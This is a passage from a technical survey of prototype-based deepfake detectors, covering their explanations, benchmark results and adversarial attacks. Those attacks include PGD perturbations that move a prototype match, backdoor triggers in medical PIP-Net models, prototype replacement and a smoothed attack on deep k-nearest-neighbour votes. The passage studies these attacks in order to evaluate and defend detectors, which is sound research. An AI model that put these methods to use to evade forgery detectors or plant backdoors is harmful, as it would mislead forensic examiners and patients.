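ProtoPNet uses the similarity scores to classify the image, but the rectangle it draws to show a match only approximates the region that produced the score. To draw it, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7×7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and finds the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels in the top 5% of similarity. Each cell in the map corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels, but its embedding can also depend on pixels well outside that square, because convolutions mix in information from neighbouring cells.

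Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, therefore traced the similarity back through the network to the input pixels. Their evaluation also includes a test of the marked box, which adds noise to everything outside it and measures the relative change in similarity:

$$\frac{|s-s'|}{s}$$

If the box contains everything that produced the match, the similarity should barely change. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6, or 25%, would mean that pixels outside the box mattered too. For forgery detection, this test could show whether a match with a patch of cheek depends on the cheek.

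The marked region may not be on the face. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, trained a ProtoPNet on frames from FaceForensics++ and found that eight out of ten prototypes responded to the background and the other two to cheeks. The network was still 93.2% accurate. The forgers had altered only the faces in these videos, so the background should contain little evidence of forgery. The background cells may have carried information from the nearby face, in which case the verdict could be sound even though the displayed patch misled the viewer.

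Lin and Wright's own network gives each prototype a separate attention head, a part of the network that mixes information among patches in its own way. This spread the prototypes over the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and cheeks. They scored the spread from 0 to 1 by combining the share of prototypes that overlapped a facial part with the share of parts that at least one prototype covered. The score rose from 0.288 for ProtoPNet to 0.654 for the best version of their network, while accuracy remained at 93.2%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the prototypes make sensible explanations.

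A high coverage score doesn't show that the prototypes respond to forgery, though. A prototype on the nose may represent the shape of a nose. The seam of a face swap may also lie at the edge of the face, where a background penalty would discourage a match. In one comparison, adding such a penalty to Lin and Wright's network reduced coverage from 0.567 to 0.478.

The same ambiguity affects DPNet. *DF-CBM* (2026) points out that such prototypes aren't constrained to match predefined types of manipulation that people understand. A projected prototype is an actual piece of a fake video, but the network doesn't label the flaw, so the viewer has to find it. *ProtoExplorer* (de Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the prototypes in deepfake detectors tend to be too similar to one another and that some are easier to interpret than others.

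### DPNet on familiar and unfamiliar fakes

Trinh and colleagues trained DPNet on FaceForensics++ and tested it on that dataset and three others. The table compares its AUC, in percent, with those of ProtoPNet, which processes only still images, and Xception, an ordinary image classifier without prototypes.

| Test videos | Xception | ProtoPNet | DPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, light compression | 92.3 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
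| FaceForensics++, heavy compression | 83.9 | 77.2 | 90.9 |
| DeepFakeDetection (unseen) | 91.3 | 84.5 | 92.4 |
| DeeperForensics (unseen) | 87.9 | 61.6 | 90.8 |
| Celeb-DF (unseen) | 63.9 | 69.3 | 68.2 |

These 2020 results showed that a detector with built-in explanations could match or beat detectors of the time that had none. Motion information helped most where compression or other distortions had damaged the image. On DeeperForensics, the detector scored 61.6% without optical flow, 88.0% with five flow fields, 90.8% with ten, and 84.9% with fifteen. Trinh and colleagues attribute the drop at fifteen to noisier input.

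The DeeperForensics result may overstate the detector's performance. The paper lists no real videos for that dataset, so the real videos needed to calculate AUC must have come from elsewhere, possibly from a source more like the training data.

Motion did not help on Celeb-DF, whose fakes have fewer visible flaws, and DPNet scored slightly below the still-image network. The gap between datasets is larger in detection rate than in AUC. At a threshold that flags 10% of real videos, DPNet caught 98% of the fakes in lightly compressed FaceForensics++ but only 26% in Celeb-DF. A version trained on heavily compressed video did slightly better on Celeb-DF, with an AUC of 71.8%.

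A prototype network may be especially prone to this problem because its set of examples is fixed. If a new face-swapping method leaves none of the flaws that the 50 fake prototypes represent, the closest match will be poor or irrelevant. On DeepFakeDetection, increasing the number of prototypes per class from 10 to 50 raised AUC from 86.2% to 92.4%, but with 100 it was 91.9%. A larger set also gives a person more examples to inspect.

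### Checking the matches over time

DPNet classifies short clips and combines their scores into a verdict on the whole video. The process also produces a trace, a record of how similar each prototype was to the video at each moment. Trinh and colleagues wrote rules for these traces in temporal logic, a formal language for stating that something is "always" or "eventually" true, and counted how many test videos satisfied them.

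Under their key-frame rule, a video judged fake must at some moment match a fake prototype more closely than it matches any real prototype at any moment. The same rule applies to videos judged real, with the classes reversed. DPNet satisfied the rule in 92.5% of traces, so there was nearly always a moment that could serve as the main evidence for the verdict.

The non-relevance rule concerns prototypes of the other class, which should stay quiet throughout. For every such prototype $p$ and every time $t$, it requires

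$$S(t,p)<0.4\quad\text{and}\quad |S(t',p)-S(t,p)|<0.1\ \text{ for } t\le t'\le t+5$$

where $S$ is the similarity. Only 21.75% of DPNet's traces satisfied this rule, compared with 45.75% of ProtoPNet's. When Trinh and colleagues dropped the second condition, DPNet's share rose to 64.75% and ProtoPNet's was 64.5%.

The difference between DPNet's two figures means that 43% of its traces failed only because some similarity changed too quickly. This is partly a consequence of using motion, since optical flow can change sharply from one frame to the next. The other failures, in about 35% of traces, are harder to excuse because at least one prototype of the wrong class reached a similarity of 0.4 or more, meaning it came within a squared distance of 1.5 of some patch.

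These failures show that a match with a fake prototype is weak evidence on its own, because real videos can produce such matches too. A viewer would need to know how often a prototype responds to real videos before giving a match much weight. The verdicts could still be correct, since the final layer adds up many similarities and a single stray match may have little effect. The rule is also strict, because any one of the 50 prototypes can break it at any moment.

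The checks also cover only the videos that Trinh and colleagues tested, so a new video, or one that an attacker has optimised against the prototypes, might not satisfy the same rules.

### PUDD

The detector in *PUDD* (Lopez Pellicer, Li and Angelov, 2024) stores examples of real faces, grouped by person, and flags a face that doesn't fit any group. It has no prototypes of fakes, so it needs no fakes for training and doesn't depend on the flaws of a particular generator.

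PUDD crops the face from a video frame and computes one embedding for the whole crop with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that it leaves unchanged. Its prototypes are real training frames in the densest parts of the embedding space, where many frames of the same person lie close together. For a new frame $x$ and person $c$, the score is

$$S_x(p^c)=\frac{\sum_m\lVert x-p^{c_m}\rVert^2}{1+\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2/\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}$$

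where $p^{c_m}$ are that person's prototypes and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the average and spread of the data. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues call this a similarity, but the numerator grows with distance. PUDD flags the frame as a possible deepfake if even the lowest score for any person is above a limit. Otherwise it names the person.

Prototype detectors such as ProtoExplorer need specialised layers and retraining for each task, according to *Why Fake?* (2026). PUDD largely avoids this drawback. Its encoder needs no training, so PUDD can learn a new set of people in 2.7 seconds.

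Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that PUDD reached 95.1% accuracy on Celeb-DF. This figure can't be compared with DPNet's 68.2%. PUDD's prototypes came from 11,723 real Celeb-DF frames of the same 59 celebrities who appear in the fakes, so this was not a cross-dataset test. The 60,847 test frames were also all fake, so a detector that flagged every frame would have scored 100%. The paper gives no false positive rate.

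The paper also compares PUDD with other detectors on a second dataset, CIFAKE, which contains small generated pictures of animals and vehicles. Each of the seven rival methods has exactly the same accuracy there as on Celeb-DF, ranging from 70.1% to 92.9%. Identical results on such different data are very unlikely, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. PUDD scored 94.6% on CIFAKE, again measured only on fakes.

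When PUDD accepts a frame, it shows the viewer the three nearest prototypes, all of them authentic images. For a frame it flags, the nearest prototypes can show only what the frame failed to resemble. PUDD marks no region and has no examples of forgery, so it can't point to a seam or a flicker. By design, it also treats fakes and unfamiliar classes the same way, so it may flag an authentic picture of someone outside the stored group.

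### Hierarchical spatial prototypes

In *Beyond Shortcut Learning*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) returned to patches but used prototypes for a different purpose. They started with CLIP, a large vision network pretrained on images and captions. After ordinary training on FaceForensics++, CLIP relied on a few cues specific to that dataset. They added a module, Hierarchical Spatial Prototypes (HSP), that uses 128 prototypes to spread the evidence over many directions in the embedding space.

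HSP operates at two points inside the network, a quarter and halfway through its layers. At each point it approximates the embedding $z_i$ of every patch by a mixture of prototypes:

$$\hat z_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{i,k}\,p_k,\qquad A_{i,k}=\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,p_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(z_i,p_j)/\tau)}$$

The weights $A_{i,k}$ add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how much of the weight goes to the closest prototypes. If $\tau=0.2$ and two prototypes have cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 to a patch, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Every patch draws on every prototype, whereas DPNet keeps only the best patch for each prototype.

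Training adds three penalties to the usual classification loss:

- The reconstruction loss measures the gap between $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$ and pulls the embeddings and the prototypes towards each other.
- The orthogonality loss penalises any cosine between two prototypes that differs from zero, which is stricter than DPNet's limit of 0.3.
- The balance loss discourages patches from varying in their use of only a few prototypes.

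The penalties had the intended effect. The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of prototypes was below 0.0005, and patches from Celeb-DF used all 128 prototypes almost equally.

HSP-CLIP generalised far better than DPNet. After training on FaceForensics++ alone, it reached an AUC of 97.1% on whole videos from the first version of Celeb-DF and 96.4% on those from the second. It averaged 94.5% over five unseen datasets, against 91.9% for the best earlier detector. On single frames it averaged 90.8%, against 85.2% for the best competing detector, and its lowest result was 86.7%, on DFDC.

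Prototypes account for only part of the progress since 2020. On single frames from the second version of Celeb-DF, CLIP scored 84.5% without HSP and 90.9% with it. The number of prototypes mattered less than using them at all, since eight already gave 89.5%. *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports 90.3% on the same dataset with a different method, also trained on FaceForensics++.

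Shuai and colleagues also examined whether the patterns CLIP associated with forgery carried over to new data. They sorted patch embeddings into 64 clusters and took the ten with the highest share of patches from fake images in training. The correlation between those shares and the same clusters' shares in Celeb-DF was 0.48 for ordinary CLIP and 0.83 with HSP. This supports their account of why HSP helps, but the size of the effect depends on how many of the clusters are compared. With thirty instead of ten, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.93.

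HSP's prototypes regularise training. Shuai and colleagues never project them onto training patches, so there are no real images to show a viewer as examples. The classifier also takes the original embeddings as input, not the mixtures of prototypes, so discarding the prototypes after training should not change the verdict. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, classifies models that don't use their prototypes during inference as offering no prototype-based explanation.

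Researchers can still map where each prototype is active. Shuai and colleagues show maps for eight prototypes, some concentrated around the eyes or mouth and others along the edge of the face. Like attention maps, these don't show that a region raised the fake score. Shuai and colleagues acknowledge that the prototypes may not correspond to recognisable traces such as blending boundaries.

Inspecting the images that activate a prototype may not reveal such a trace either. In *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, the images behind prototypes of real pictures shared features such as complex natural scenes, which would be weak evidence that a camera took them. Shuai and colleagues suggest that future versions train the prototypes with masks of the forged region or with separate tasks for different kinds of manipulation.

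## Attacks on prototype matching

A match between a suspect patch and a prototype is informative only if patches with similar embeddings also look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, stated ProtoPNet's assumption that two patches have similar embeddings if and only if they look similar to a person. They produced counterexamples in both directions in ProtoPNets trained on photographs of 200 bird species. Some patches had close embeddings but looked quite different, and others looked the same but had distant embeddings.

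### Moving a match from head to stomach

The attack starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. The aim is to make the same prototype match the stomach. Let $g_p(x)_{ij}$ be the similarity between prototype $p$ and the embedding in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid for image $x$. Let $S$ be the cells where the prototype matches now and $T$ the cells where the attacker wants it to match. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

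$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255}\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T} g_p(x+\delta)_{ij}-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} g_p(x+\delta)_{ij}$$

The perturbation should raise the average similarity on the stomach and lower it on the head, without changing any pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. Suppose the similarity averages 5 on the head and 1 on the stomach, so the objective is 1 − 5 = −4. If the perturbation changes these averages to 2 and 4.5, the objective rises to 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and ProtoPNet will probably draw its box around the stomach.

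Hoffmann and colleagues solved this problem with 40 steps of PGD, perturbing only the relevant patches. In one of their examples, the head prototype ended up more similar to the stomach than it had been to the head. A person could not see the noise, and the network still predicted the right species.

To measure how often the attack works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs for each network and attacked the five best-matching prototypes in each. They counted an attack as successful if, for any of the five, another patch became a better match than the original. This criterion is generous, because one prototype is enough and the new patch could be right next to the old one.

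They also tried the standard defence, adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder and training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy when PGD targets the label | Images with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
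| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

Adversarial training prevented about two thirds of the attacks that had otherwise succeeded, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Hoffmann and colleagues used a quick version with one gradient step per image, which trained the network only to keep its labels stable. Training it directly to keep its matches stable might give a better trade-off, but they did not try this.

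The earlier attack from *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, which made a 2 match a prototype for 0, works in a similar way. It targeted PrototypeDL, a digit classifier with 15 prototypes, each representing a whole digit. The attack increases the distance to prototypes of the correct digit, reduces the distance to the others and penalises any change of label. The distance from the 2 to the nearest "2" prototype rose from 0.23 to 1.12, while the distance to the nearest "0" prototype fell from 1.10 to 0.94. The label could stay the same because the final layer bases it on all 15 distances. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, about ten times the limit in the bird experiment if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

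PrototypeDL was vulnerable even though it met a formal stability requirement for self-explaining models. The requirement limits how much the weights on the matches may vary between similar inputs. PrototypeDL met it because its weights are constant, but the requirement doesn't cover the encoder that produces the matches.

### Compression traces behind a match

To produce the opposite failure, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species at JPEG quality 20, left those of the other 100 unchanged, and trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture. Compression now helped identify the species, since it ruled out half of them. A person can hardly see the compression traces and would expect a photograph and its compressed copy to match the same prototypes equally well.

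In the paper's examples, removing the compression sharply reduced the similarity to the best-matching prototype, and other prototypes often took the top places. With a ResNet-18 encoder, accuracy was 80.2% on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training images, but 44.8% on the uncompressed originals. With the other two encoders, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 46.1% and from 81.1% to 49.6%. Photographs of the 100 uncompressed species are identical in both tests, so the entire drop comes from the other species. If the two groups of species have about the same number of test photographs, ResNet-18's accuracy on the compressed species fell by about 71 percentage points.

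A viewer would have had no reason to suspect this, because the display showed one patch of a bird beside another. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in a ProtoPNet trained on photographs that included horses, some with a watermark in the corner. For one horse prototype, the heatmap covered both the watermark and the grass around it, so a viewer could not tell which mattered. They traced the similarity back through the network's layers, the method that Schlinge and colleagues later used, and found that the watermark's text mattered.

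Gautam and colleagues found that most of the prototypes had picked up features of such artifacts, so deleting a single prototype would not fix the problem.

Hoffmann and colleagues had more success changing the training data by giving every training image a 50% chance of compression. Similarities became more stable, though compression still affected them. With a ResNet-18 encoder, the model reached 74.7% accuracy on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original photographs, close to the 75.8% that an ordinary ProtoPNet with the same encoder scored on the originals.

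### Changing pixels outside the marked box

ProtoPNet marks a match with a box, but the embeddings inside the box can depend on pixels outside it. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measures how far an attacker can exploit this. The attack uses PGD to reduce the similarity of the best-matching prototype while changing only pixels outside its box.

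The two main measures, the shift of the box and the fall in similarity, are averages over all test images. The shift is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the boxes before and after the attack, so it is 0 if the box stays in place and 1 if the new box doesn't overlap the old one. The fall in similarity is relative to the original value, as in the test of the marked box by Schlinge and colleagues.

Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and three related networks on the bird photographs. They also retrained each network in several ways, and the table includes the version of each they judged best. All figures are percentages.

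| Network | Shift of the box | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, retrained | 9.0 | 0.1 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 30.0 | 8.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
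| ProtoTree, retrained | 20.7 | 1.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

In the original ProtoPNet, an average of 13.5 additional prototypes of wrong species overtook the attacked one. ProtoPNet's similarity fell by 7.0% instead of 23.7% when it used VGG16, an encoder whose embeddings depend on a smaller part of the image. This supports the view that the problem comes from how widely the encoder mixes information.

The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.4, far more than in the head-to-stomach experiment if both use the same scale. The results therefore show how much a match depends on its surroundings, but they don't show that an attacker could exploit this without visibly changing the image.

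Retraining used two techniques. One processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the matched region blacked out, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. This added about 40% to the training time. The other technique covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. Random covering alone reduced ProtoPNet's fall in similarity to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unmodified images from 76.4% to 78.6%. Unlike adversarial training, this defence did not reduce accuracy, but it addresses a narrower weakness.

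### Replacing prototypes and planting backdoors

An attacker with access to the model can change the reference examples. *Birds look like cars* demonstrates this on ProtoViT, a prototype network with a transformer encoder. The attack replaces each prototype in a trained bird classifier with the most similar patch embedding from a collection of car photographs. It then retrains the final layer to make up for the lost accuracy.

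Using car prototypes instead of bird prototypes lowered the score of the best of the three classifiers from 87.2% to 85.7%. The middle one fell from 86.1% to 83.6%, and the smallest from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one correct classification, the strongest evidence was the resemblance between a bird's eye and a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

Projecting prototypes onto real patches is supposed to give each one a meaning that people can check. The experiment shows that a network can classify birds well even when its projected prototypes are unrelated to birds. The encoder still extracts useful information about birds, and the final layer can learn to use almost any set of sufficiently varied reference points.

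The paper also describes backdoor attacks on PIP-Net, another prototype network, trained on images of skin lesions and bone X-rays. A small trigger pattern in one corner of the image makes the network change its diagnosis. One version of the attack trains the network to give nearly the same explanation with the trigger as without it. The other lets the explanation change, which can produce convincing but false evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

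With the most vulnerable encoder, the attack that preserves the explanation changed 91.0% of skin lesion diagnoses when the trigger was present, and the attack that lets the explanation change altered 97.3%. Accuracy on images without the trigger barely changed, from 87.6% before the attacks to 87.5% and 87.6% after them, respectively. Inspecting the prototypes would not reveal the backdoor either, because none of the images used to display them contains the trigger.

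These attacks require control over the model or its training, so they matter most to someone who gets a detector from an outside supplier. Replacing the prototypes works only on networks that project them onto training patches, and PIP-Net does not do this.

### Guarantees for nearest-prototype classifiers

Some prototype classifiers come with a proof that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter its label. These classifiers give an image the class of its nearest prototype. Suppose an image $z$ is at distance $d^+$ from the nearest prototype of its correct class and at a larger distance $d^-$ from the nearest prototype of any other class. An attacker replaces $z$ with an image $x$ within distance $r$ of $z$.

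The triangle inequality limits what this can achieve. A detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, so moving by $r$ can change the distance to any prototype by at most $r$. The nearest correct prototype is now at most $d^+ + r$ away, and every wrong one is still at least $d^- - r$ away. The label is therefore safe as long as $d^+ + r < d^- - r$, or

$$r < \frac{d^- - d^+}{2}$$

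If an image is at distance 2 from the nearest prototype of its assigned class and 5 from the nearest prototype of any other class, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter its label, whichever attack produces it. Saralajew and colleagues derived this bound in 2020 for distances defined by a norm or a slightly more general measure. Voráček and Hein showed in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) that the proof needs only the triangle inequality.

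The same reasoning applies to the displayed match. The nearest prototype stays nearest if the change is smaller than half the gap between its distance and that of the second-nearest. This gap may be much smaller than the gap between classes, since two prototypes of the same class are often close together. An attacker may then be able to change the match without changing the label.

The bound is also cautious. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the boundary between two prototypes $w^+$ and $w^-$ is a flat surface, and the exact distance to it is

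$$\frac{(d^-)^2-(d^+)^2}{2\lVert w^+-w^-\rVert}$$

If the prototypes in the example are 4 apart, this gives 21/8, or about 2.6, instead of 1.5. For an earlier prototype classifier of handwritten digits, the simple bound guaranteed the correct label for 34.4% of test images against changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.58. The exact distances, which Voráček and Hein calculated, guaranteed it for 67.1%. Their own classifier reached 73.0%, compared with 62.8% for the best neural network in their comparison that had a non-probabilistic guarantee.

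These classifiers compare raw pixels, which works for digits but works poorly for photographs. ProtoPNet and DPNet compare embeddings, so the triangle inequality only bounds the effect of changes in the embedding space. An attacker changes pixels, and an encoder may turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in the embedding. These two networks also add up many similarities instead of using only the nearest prototype, so they would need a different bound even in the embedding space.

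*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) gives a condition under which robustness to embedding changes implies robustness to pixel changes. The encoder must move an image's embedding by no more than $L$ times the size of any change to the image. A label that is safe against embedding changes of up to $\epsilon$ is then also safe against pixel changes of up to $\epsilon/L$. With $\epsilon=1.5$ and $L=100$, the guaranteed radius is only 0.015. Without a known value of $L$, there is no guarantee for pixel changes.

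One of Voráček and Hein's experiments shows that a guarantee against changes in feature space may give little protection against changes to pixels. They classified small colour photographs using a distance between features computed by a fixed neural network. This distance matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel differences do. The classifier was 80.3% accurate, and for 40.5% of test images the label was guaranteed to stay correct under changes up to a set distance in feature space. When they attacked the pixels, accuracy fell to 49% with changes of 1/255, 2% with 4/255 and 0% with 8/255. The guarantee was still valid, but these attacks moved the features further than the distance it covered.

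Khan and colleagues trained encoders to be less sensitive to small changes in an image by adding random noise to each training image and penalising any large change this caused in its embedding. On handwritten digits, their prototype classifier was about 53% accurate when PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the penalty, accuracy was close to zero.

The method was less effective on photographs. On one standard set, accuracy without an attack fell from 79.2% to 76.5%, and an attack designed to find the smallest successful change needed one of 0.194 with or without the penalty. The encoder exceeded the intended stretch limit on 95% of sampled pairs, so the training provides no formal guarantee.

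In early experiments, Khan and colleagues mistakenly let the attack maximise the stretch penalty along with the classification loss. This weakened the attack and made the classifier look much more robust than it was.

### Implications for forgery detectors

All of these experiments used birds, cars, digits, medical images or everyday objects, so any conclusion about forgery detectors is an inference. The head-to-stomach attack should apply most directly, because DPNet also takes each prototype's best match over all patches. An attacker could leave the "fake" verdict in place and move the match from the seam of a face swap to an untouched cheek. An examiner who saw nothing wrong with the cheek might then dismiss a correct warning. DPNet's use of motion would complicate the attack, since the perturbation would also change the optical flow.

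Bad matches would also be harder to notice. Anyone can see that a headlight is not a bird's eye, but a patch of skin with a forgery trace may look just like one without it. Hoffmann and colleagues raise the same concern about medical images, where people are less able to spot a flawed explanation.

The compression experiment needs a different interpretation in forensics. A bird classifier should give the same result for two photographs that look alike, but a forgery detector often has to separate patches that look identical to a person. A break in the JPEG grid at the edge of a pasted car is legitimate evidence, but compression is misleading if the fakes in the training data were saved at a lower quality than the real photographs. A pair of matching patches could look the same whether the match reflects legitimate evidence or this difference in the training data.

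To test whether the fake prototypes represent forgery or just a file setting, one could compress authentic photographs in the same way as the training fakes and count how many begin to match those prototypes. If many do, the prototypes probably represent the file setting. Random compression during training worked well for birds, where compression carries no information about species, but it could make detection worse here because much of the evidence that a picture is forged may lie in its compression.

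Defences against small perturbations have a similar drawback. If a detector guarantees the label "authentic" for every image within a certain distance of a real photograph, it must also accept any forgery within that distance. Changing 100 pixel values by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves an image an $\ell_2$ distance of 1. A detector with a guaranteed radius of 1.5 around the original would therefore label the edited image authentic, even if the edit removed a small but important detail.

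## Checking an input against clean training examples

Prototype networks compare an image with a few learned examples of each class. The detectors in this section use clean training images more directly, by checking whether the network processes a suspect image the way it processes clean images with the same label. If a network labels a picture "cat" but its internal calculations are very different from those for the cats in its training data, a perturbation may have caused the label. Researchers have tested these detectors on adversarial inputs, mostly small pictures of digits and everyday objects, so we can only infer how well they would detect forgeries.

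### Deep k-nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the $k$ training examples closest to it. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, applied this idea to every layer of a trained neural network. Their method, DkNN, stores each layer's output for every training image, without retraining the network. For a new image, it finds the $k$ training images with the most similar outputs at each layer.

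Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to whole objects. Because an adversarial perturbation is small, the early layers should still place the image near training images of its true class. The perturbation's effect grows from layer to layer until the last layers place the image in the wrong class. The labels of the neighbouring training images should therefore disagree more across layers than they do for a clean image.

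DkNN counts the disagreements. For an image $x$ and a candidate label $j$, the count is

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\left|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\right|$$

where $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of the $k$ neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. Some clean images also have mixed neighbours, so DkNN needs to know how much disagreement is normal. It uses a calibration set of clean, labelled images that played no part in training. Let $A$ be the counts for these images with their true labels. Then

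$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{a\in A : a\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

is the share of calibration images with at least as much disagreement as $x$ has for label $j$. DkNN predicts the label with the highest share, and that share is the prediction's credibility.

Take a digit classifier with two layers and $k=5$. The table shows the neighbours' labels for a clean 6 and for a perturbed copy.

| Image | Neighbours at layer 1 | Neighbours at layer 2 | Count for "6" | Count for "5" |
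|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Perturbed 6 | 6, 6, 6, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the counts for ten calibration images are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Seven of them are at least 1, so DkNN labels the clean image "6" with a credibility of 0.7. For the perturbed image, one calibration count is at least 5 and none is 6 or more. DkNN wrongly labels it "5", but with a credibility of only 0.1.

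DkNN also reports a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-highest share. In this example it is 1 for both images, because no label other than the predicted one has any support. Confidence only compares the labels with one another, so credibility is needed to measure whether the training data support the predicted label.

Low credibility can also result from an unfamiliar input rather than an attack. When Papernot and McDaniel gave a digit classifier pictures of letters, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's probability for its chosen digit averaged 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%. A forensic detector built this way might also assign low credibility to an authentic photograph from an unfamiliar camera.

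The neighbours can also help explain a label. In one example, a standard classifier gave the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. The nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with the ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours were tennis players, mostly in white and on grass. This suggests that the ball mattered for the first label. But the display included neighbours only from the predicted class, so it couldn't reveal whether other nearby training images had different labels. It also didn't mark which part of the photograph made it similar to the neighbours shown.

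### DkNN under standard attacks

On clean images, DkNN with $k=75$ was about as accurate as the underlying network. Papernot and McDaniel attacked the network with three standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step of the kind that PGD repeats, the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The table gives accuracy in percent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on a set of traffic signs.

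| Images | Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| MNIST | C&W | 0.7 | 94.4 |
| Traffic signs | FGSM | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| Traffic signs | BIM | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Traffic signs | C&W | 3.0 | 74.5 |

DkNN recovered the correct label for most images altered by the C&W attack, probably because that attack moves an image only just across the boundary between classes, leaving many of its neighbours in the true class. It recovered far fewer after the BIM attack. But most of its wrong predictions had low credibility, so a user could have rejected them.

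These attacks targeted only the network. Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack on DkNN itself. The attack picks a training image from another class and perturbs the input until the two have similar outputs at the first layer, which should make their outputs similar at later layers too. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and on 70.0% of house-number photographs with changes of up to 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel noted that many of the successful images had become ambiguous or looked like the wrong digit to a person as well.

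### Giving the neighbour vote a gradient

That attack involved a harder task than necessary, because an attacker can change the label by getting enough neighbours from the wrong class, without closely matching one particular image. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, targeted the neighbours' vote directly.

PGD and similar attacks need a gradient, and the vote doesn't provide a useful one. A training image gets one vote if it is among the $k$ nearest to the input and none otherwise. Moving the input slightly usually leaves the list of neighbours unchanged, so the gradient is zero. When the list does change, the vote jumps. Either way, the attacker can't tell from the vote which small change would bring another training image closer to being among the $k$ nearest.

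Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the jump with a smooth curve, the sigmoid $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-au})$, where $a$ sets the steepness. For an input $z$, their attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} w_i\,\sigma\left(\lVert f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(z+\delta)\rVert_2-\eta_\lambda\right)$$

within the limit on the size of $\delta$. Here $f_\lambda$ is the output of layer $\lambda$, the $x_i$ are $m$ training images chosen in advance, and $w_i$ is 1 for images of the target class and −1 for images of the original class. The threshold $\eta_\lambda$ is the average distance from a training image to its $k$-th neighbour, which stands in for the distance within which an image has a vote.

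Suppose the threshold is 5 and $a=4$, the steepness that Sitawarin and Wagner used. A target-class image at distance 5.5 has no vote and adds $\sigma(0.5)=0.88$ to the sum. If a perturbation reduces the distance to 5.3, the image still has no vote, but its term falls to 0.77. The attacker can see from this drop that the change helped and continue in the same direction. An image at distance 10 has almost no effect on the gradient, so the attack concentrates on images near the threshold.

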